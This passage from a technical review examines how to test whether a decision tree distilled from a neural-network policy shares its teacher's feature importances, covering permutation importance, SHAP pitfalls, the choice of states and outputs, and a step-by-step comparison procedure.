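When an attribution penalty makes a student's attributions match its teacher's, the match shows that training succeeded, but it is no longer independent evidence that the two models use their inputs in the same way. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, argues more generally that matching a teacher on one observable quantity doesn't imply matching it on others.

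A constructed example shows how far apart two measures can be. As in Lakkaraju and Bastani's example, let x₁ and x₂ be equal on every real input, but let the models output numbers:

$$T = x_2,\qquad S = x_1 + 0.01\,\sin\!\big(100(x_2-x_1)\big).$$

On real inputs the two features are equal, so the sine term is zero and the student's output matches the teacher's. The gradients match too, because the sine term has a slope of −1 in x₁ and +1 in x₂ at these inputs, which changes the student's gradient from (1, 0) to the teacher's (0, 1). A penalty on gradient differences would therefore be zero on all real data, including held-out data. But the student still relies almost entirely on x₁, since shuffling x₂ changes its output by at most 0.01, while it can change the teacher's by any amount.

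Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise ripple, but other penalties can fail without one. In the original example, both models have the same conditional SHAP values, so a penalty on differences in those values would be zero from the start and would not correct the student.

A better test uses a measure that works differently from the one in the loss. For a student trained to match gradients, an analyst could change features and compare how often the two models' outputs change. Another gradient-based heatmap would be a weaker check because it may miss the same differences that the loss misses. The analyst should also test a student trained without the penalty that has similar fidelity. If both students do equally well, the penalty had no benefit that the test can detect.

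Choosing between finished students raises the same problem. Suppose an analyst fits 20 trees to a cart-pole policy and reports the one whose ranking of the four features best matches the teacher's. If the rankings were random and independent, the chance that at least one tree matched exactly would be

$$1-\left(\tfrac{23}{24}\right)^{20} = 0.57.$$

The analyst would need to check the chosen tree with a different measure.

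### Could a policy tree learn this way?

A brief search found no study that trained a decision tree to imitate a policy and also match the policy's attributions. SILVER comes closest, using the teacher's SHAP values to choose training states. Qian and colleagues compute SHAP values for the teacher but fit their trees only to its actions. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* also starts from recorded states and actions, then measures the reward after each cut to a tree. Converting the network exactly into a tree would remove the need for a penalty on mismatched attributions, but the resulting trees are too large to read.

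One obstacle is that CART has no place for an attribution penalty. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) partly addresses this by using gradient descent to train trees with single-feature splits, including trees that serve as policies in PPO. Such a method could in principle include a penalty, but it would need to use permutation importance or SHAP values. Input gradients would not work because a tree's output is constant within each leaf, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

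Adding shuffled inputs to the training data, as Sen and colleagues did for classifiers, may be simpler. For the power-grid trees, an engineer could shuffle the busbar settings among recorded states, ask the network for its action in each new state, and refit the tree with CART. If the network responds mainly to line loads, a tree that relies on busbar settings would make many errors on this data. Permutation importance would then be close to what the tree was trained to match, so the engineer would need another test. The engineer could change power demand in the simulator, which alters the line loads in a physically consistent way, and check whether the network and the tree change their actions in the same states.

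## Where the comparisons fail

When a student's feature importances differ from its teacher's, the models may really use their inputs differently, or the analyst may have scored the two models differently. Scoring errors can also make two different models look alike. Most of these errors have known causes and remedies, though some remedies create new problems.

### Different measures for the two models

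A tree's Gini importances cost nothing to compute and a network has none, so it is tempting to compare them with the network's SHAP values or gradients. Stieger's rankings mixed measures in this way. Let G(S) be the student's normalised Gini importance for a feature, and let P(S) and P(T) be the student's and teacher's normalised permutation importances. A mixed comparison then has two parts:

$$G(S)-P(T)=\big[G(S)-P(S)\big]+\big[P(S)-P(T)\big].$$

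The first bracket compares two measures on one model. Only the second compares the models.

In the 100-state cart-pole example, the tree reproduces the teacher exactly and each feature has half of the total permutation importance in both models, so the second bracket is zero. The tree's Gini importances are two thirds and one third, so half the summed difference is 0.17, all of it due to the measure. The brackets can also cancel. If another teacher had permutation importances of two thirds and one third, the tree's Gini importances would match them, even though the tree relies equally on both features. Computing permutation importance for the tree too avoids both errors and takes only a few more runs of a fast model.

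The choice of measure matters less for some models. Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, trained up to 300 boosted trees to predict from 13 features whether a school student would answer a question correctly. They ranked the features by SHAP value, by permutation importance and by split gain, the boosted-tree counterpart of Gini importance. They then removed the top features of each ranking, retrained the model and measured its AUC, the chance that it scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The full model's AUC was 0.777 on the larger of two datasets:

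| Features removed | SHAP | Split gain | Permutation | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.733 | 0.767 |
| 3 | 0.715 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.757 |
| 5 | 0.647 | 0.647 | 0.668 | 0.750 |
| 7 | 0.632 | 0.632 | 0.586 | 0.708 |
| 9 | 0.568 | 0.596 | 0.568 | 0.688 |

All three rankings did much better than random choice, with one exception, and none was consistently best. The exception was on the smaller dataset, where removing the top feature by split gain left an AUC of 0.784, slightly above the random average of 0.780. Removing the top feature by either of the other measures left 0.763.

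A single small tree may give less reliable feature importances than an ensemble, because it has no other trees to average out a chance choice of split at the root. Retraining can also hide differences between rankings, since removing either of two similar features may reduce accuracy by the same amount.

SHAP comes in several versions. Conditional SHAP values can give credit to a feature that the model ignores, whereas ordinary ones give it zero, as *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes. An analyst who used one of these versions for the network and the other for the tree could find different feature importances even if the two models always gave the same outputs.

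TreeSHAP offers a similar choice, filling in missing features either from the proportions of training data that went down each branch or from a background sample of inputs. In the study by Padi and colleagues, the two options gave nearly the same ranking (Spearman 0.989 and 0.996 on the two datasets), but the second and third features swapped places on the smaller dataset. A network has no branches, so only the background sample works for both models, and both should use the same sample. Replacing missing features with a single reference input is riskier. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally.

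### Shuffled inputs unlike the training data

Using permutation importance for both models doesn't solve every problem. If a model's inputs include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy creates pregnant men. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, studied the effect with a known function of ten features:

$$y=x_1+x_2+x_3+x_4+x_5+0x_6+0.5x_7+0.8x_8+1.2x_9+1.5x_{10}+\text{noise}.$$

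Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 examples. Every feature was uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and only x₁ and x₂ were ever correlated. When all the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them by their coefficients for all three types of model. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, it still did so for the linear models, but for the forests and networks it ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one.

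A simpler function shows why the forests err. If y is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant to y but strongly correlated with x₁, the training data have almost no examples with a low x₁ and a high x₂. For such an input, each tree predicts an average from either the low end or the high end of the data, so the forest's output depends on x₂ as well as x₁. Neural networks trained on such data made widely different predictions where the data had almost no examples.

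Hooker and Mentch treat the resulting importances as errors because they want to learn about the function behind the data. For an analyst who wants to learn about a network, its response to unrealistic inputs is still a fact about that network. The same distinction applies to a result in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (Chamma, Engemann and Thirion, 2023), which shows that in linear models an irrelevant feature can keep a non-zero permutation importance however much test data the analyst collects. Suppose the truth is y = x₁ and the model has learned 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Shuffling x₂ raises the mean squared error by 0.018. This increase correctly reflects the model's use of x₂, though it would mislead an analyst studying how y is generated.

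Extrapolation can still distort a comparison between different types of model. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature test and found inflated importances for x₁ and x₂ in the forests but not in the neural networks. A forest that imitated such a network could therefore have higher importances for those features than the network, even if the two models agreed closely on real data.

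Their test on Boston house prices shows how large the distortion can be. In a linear regression with interactions between pairs of features, shuffling ZN, the share of land zoned for large plots, raised the mean squared error by about 220, though always guessing the mean price would give an error of only about 84. SHAP values had the same problem. One house with a predicted value of 6 (in thousands of dollars) got a SHAP value of 448 for its property-tax rate, and one of the predictions used to calculate it was about −1,000. A random forest fitted to the same data was much less affected, because a regression tree's output is an average of training labels and can't fall outside the range of those labels. If a tree imitated the regression, the two models' importances could differ enormously because of inputs that never occur.

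One remedy is to shuffle only the part of a feature that the other features don't predict. Chamma and colleagues predict the feature from the others with a random forest, shuffle the prediction errors and add them back to the predictions. Borgonovo and colleagues show that this can still produce values outside the feature's range. They therefore transform each feature to have a normal distribution, shuffle the errors on that scale and transform the results back. If the transformed features are jointly normal, the new inputs have the same distribution as the real ones.

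In the house-price regression, the first method reduced the importance of ZN from about 220 to 0.72. A second method, which replaces a feature with artificial values called knockoffs, reduced it only to 54, so the result depends heavily on the method. A third method moves feature values only within narrow intervals. In the ten-feature test, one index based on this method gave importance values and rankings far from the true ones.

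Restricted shuffling also measures a different quantity, the conditional importance described earlier. In the ten-feature test, the true importances of x₁ and x₂ fall from 0.167 to 0.033, below that of x₇, whose coefficient is half as large.

Conditional importance prevents false disagreement between a student and its teacher, but it leaves little room for any disagreement when fidelity is high. As shown earlier, the two models' conditional importances can differ by at most twice their rate of disagreement on real inputs. A match therefore adds almost nothing to what fidelity already showed.

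Hooker and Mentch also consider retraining the model without a feature. Retraining a control policy this way would create a new policy instead of explaining the original. They regard removing or shuffling correlated features in pairs, and then retraining, as the most reliable check. Without retraining, an analyst can still shuffle a pair by moving the values of x₁ and x₂ together from one input to another, which creates no unrealistic combinations within the pair.

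When x₁ and x₂ in the ten-feature function have a correlation of 0.9, shuffling them together gives the pair an importance of 0.63. A student that used 2x₁ in place of x₁ + x₂ would give the pair a similar importance, 0.67. When the features are shuffled separately, each has an importance of 0.17 in the original function, but in the student x₁ has 0.67 and x₂ has 0. The analyst could conclude that the student had inherited the importance of the pair but not how it divides between the two features.

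Grouping features or preserving correlations does not ensure that the inputs are possible. In an experiment by Burger with five features from census records, adding random noise made 73% of the artificial records impossible, mostly by making capital gains or losses negative. Noise with the same correlations as the data did no better, but resampling real records avoided the problem.

### Which inputs to score

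A policy's importances also depend on the states used to compute them. Suppose two controllers both push right whenever the pole's angle or velocity is high, but test runs from different starting positions take them through different mixes of states:

| Pole angle | Pole velocity | Controller A's states | Controller B's states |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | 50 | 50 |
| low | high | 10 | 40 |
| high | low | 10 | 10 |
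| high | high | 30 | 0 |

Angle and velocity both have a permutation importance of 0.26 on A's states, but 0.14 and 0.44 respectively on B's. Half the sum of the absolute differences between the normalised importances is 0.26, even though the controllers follow the same rule.

A narrow choice of states can cause the opposite error. If the analyst keeps only states with a high angle, both controllers always push right and every importance is zero. Any other controller that always pushes right in those states would appear to match them. Testing only under stress, such as when a power line is near its limit, carries the same risk if one action dominates in those states.

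Fidelity also depends on which inputs it is measured on. Burger trained a neural network on a two-dimensional classification task and picked 50 points where it was almost undecided between the classes. For each point, he fitted a logistic-regression surrogate to the network's outputs on random inputs nearby. The mean squared difference between the surrogate's and network's probabilities was 0.109 within a distance of 0.3 of the chosen point, but 0.054 over all the test inputs. Only 4.3% of the test inputs were that close, so the larger error there had little effect on the overall figure. Compared with a constant guess, the surrogates reduced the error by an average of 74% overall but only 26% close to the point. A surrogate policy could likewise have high average fidelity and still imitate the teacher poorly in the rare states where a small change would alter the teacher's action.

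The inputs used to fit a surrogate can also change its importances without changing its fidelity. In another experiment, Burger used linear surrogates to explain 250 predictions of a random forest. He fitted them either to real records near each case or to the same records with some or all features shuffled. Shuffling changed the top feature in 16% to 20% of cases, while the squared error on held-out records stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. However, drawing a new sample of real records also changed it in 8% of cases, so sampling variation may explain 40% to 50% of the changes.

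An analyst should score the network and the tree on the same states, chosen to suit the purpose. To explain a network in service, the analyst should use states that the network visits. If the tree will replace the network, the states that the tree visits matter more. Stress tests should be reported separately, because the common states would outweigh them in a combined sample.

### Which output to score

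The two models' importances must also refer to the same output. Suppose that shuffling a feature lowers the teacher's probability of pushing right from 0.99 to 0.51. The feature strongly affects the probability but doesn't change the chosen action. A tree that outputs only actions could reproduce every choice and still seem to ignore a feature that the teacher uses. Converting the teacher's probabilities to actions first would make the comparison fair, but it would not measure the feature's effect on the teacher's confidence.

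A third possibility is to score the long-run result, as Gross (2026) did in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*. The paper uses a simulated treatment task built from about 17,000 patient records, with 717 states, each described by 47 features. In each state, a policy chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Gross trained a PPO network and used a program called a model checker to calculate the exact probability of survival under its policy. The probability was 0.8751, the best any policy could achieve in the simulation.

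Gross then cut the network's connections from one input at a time and recalculated the survival probability. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was by far the most important input. To check this, he shuffled each input and recorded changes in the network's chosen action. The same input ranked first in 93.4% of states.

The two outputs agreed about the top feature, but they needn't agree in general. Several treatments can be equally good in the same state, so a feature that only affects the choice among them would matter for the action but not for survival. Removing a feature from this network also can't lower the survival probability by more than 0.242, because even the worst policy in the simulation has a survival probability of 0.633.

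Long-run results are also hard to use for comparing a teacher with a student that performs badly. If the student crashes on nearly every landing, removing a feature can hardly make it worse, so all its importances will be small. Long-run results show which features matter for safety or reward, but changes in action are a better test of whether two models use their inputs alike.

Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the previous dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. As suggested earlier, the power-grid tree may also have relied on a record of past actions, but in the sepsis study the network itself relies on one. So when a tree ranks a record of past actions highest, that does not prove that the tree misrepresents its teacher.

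### When SHAP gives zero to a relevant feature

Even with the same measure, inputs and output for both models, a SHAP value can be easy to misread. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give a small example with two features that are each 0 or 1. They analyse the input (1, 1). The same calculation gives the other three rows:

| x₁ | x₂ | Output | SHAP value of x₁ | SHAP value of x₂ |
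|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

When x₁ is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of x₂. At (1, 1), only changing x₁ can change the output, yet x₁ gets a SHAP value of zero and x₂ gets 0.25.

The SHAP value of x₁ is zero because two effects cancel. The average output is 0.75, and learning that x₁ = 1 raises the expected output to 1, an increase of 0.25. If x₂ = 1 is already known, the expected output is 1.25, and learning that x₁ = 1 lowers it by 0.25. The SHAP value is the average of these two changes. For x₂, the changes are 0.5 and 0, so its SHAP value is 0.25.

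Defenders of SHAP can reply that it divides up the difference between this output and the average, and isn't meant to show which feature would change the output if altered. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that a SHAP value of zero at one input doesn't mean the model ignores the feature, and recommends checking how the value varies across inputs. Here the values for x₁ range from −0.5 to 0.5, with a mean absolute value of 0.25, so the feature would still show up in a global score.

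*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers the argument that the two approaches measure different things. It responds that people commonly take a SHAP value of zero to mean that the feature had no importance for the prediction, and that examples of this kind disprove that reading. SHAP does measure what its formula defines, but an analyst can't tell from a single value whether changing a feature would change the output.

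This can produce false agreement between a student and its teacher. Suppose the teacher is the function in the table and the student outputs 0.5 + 0.5x₂. At (1, 1), both models output 1 and have SHAP values of 0 for x₁ and 0.25 for x₂, so ShapGAP is zero at that input. But changing x₁ there would alter only the teacher's output, and changing x₂ would alter only the student's. Averaging over all four inputs reveals the difference, giving a Euclidean ShapGAP of 0.43.

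Létoffé and colleagues propose an alternative that gives credit to features whose values are enough to guarantee the output. At (1, 1), all the credit goes to x₁. In their tests, the average top-weighted overlap between its rankings and SHAP's ranged from 0.84 for a decision tree on a flower dataset to zero for a network that classified handwritten digits. This shows that the choice of method matters, but not that SHAP was wrong in each case, because the methods measure different things.

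SHAP values can mislead in another way when features interact. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a heart-disease model in which the SHAP value for age rises with age among patients similar to the one being explained. Yet increasing that patient's age alone lowers the predicted risk, because the increase also changes the SHAP values of other features.

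The problem disappears if the model is additive, like the students that Tan and colleagues trained. Günther and colleagues test whether a model is close to additive in a local region by measuring, for each feature, how much its SHAP value varies among inputs that share a value for that feature. If this variance is at most ε for all d features, some additive model matches the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With four features and ε = 0.0001, the root-mean-square error is at most 0.04. If either the teacher or the student fails this test, the analyst should also change the features directly and compare the models' outputs.

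### A test procedure

The following procedure asks whether a policy tree has inherited its teacher's importances:

1. Choose the states, the output and the measures of agreement before computing any importances. A reasonable default is to use states the teacher visits and score changes in the chosen action. The analyst should report one measure of amount and one of order, with their chance levels and a fixed rule for ties.
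2. Train several teachers that differ only in their random seed, and distil several trees from each. Five of each would be a practical minimum. Also train some trees on the task without a teacher.
3. Group strongly correlated features, using only the recorded states, before computing any importances.
4. Compute permutation importance for every model on the same states with the same shuffles. Do this for each group and for each feature, and keep the raw totals.
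5. Record how often each student disagrees with its teacher on the real and the shuffled states. The previous step has already produced the outputs. If disagreement is rare on real states but common on shuffled ones, differences in importance may come from states that never occur.
6. Compare each tree with its own teacher, with the other teachers and with random importances. Compare the teachers with one another, and the trees trained without a teacher with all the teachers.
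7. Check the main finding by changing features in a simulator, where the other variables can respond realistically.

The comparisons in step 6 provide a scale for the result. Suppose half the summed difference averages 0.40 for random importances, 0.15 between two teachers and 0.25 between a tree and its own teacher. The tree has then closed (0.40 − 0.25)/(0.40 − 0.15) = 60% of the gap between random importances and a retrained network.

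A retrained network is a useful benchmark, but a tree can exceed it because the tree copies one particular network and can be closer to that network than another network would be. The analyst can estimate the actual limit by computing the same teacher's importances twice with different shuffles, since no student can be expected to match the teacher more closely than those two sets of scores match each other.

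Comparing each tree with the other teachers as well as its own helps show what it inherited. Five teachers with five trees each give 25 pairs of a tree and its own teacher, and 100 pairs of a tree and another teacher. If the trees are no closer to their own teachers than to the others, their importances reflect what the teachers have in common, most likely the task, and are weak evidence about any particular network. Because the 125 pairs share models, the uncertainty should be estimated by resampling whole teachers together with their trees.

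This comparison isn't possible if the only teacher is a deployed network that nobody can retrain, but the trees trained without a teacher still provide a baseline.
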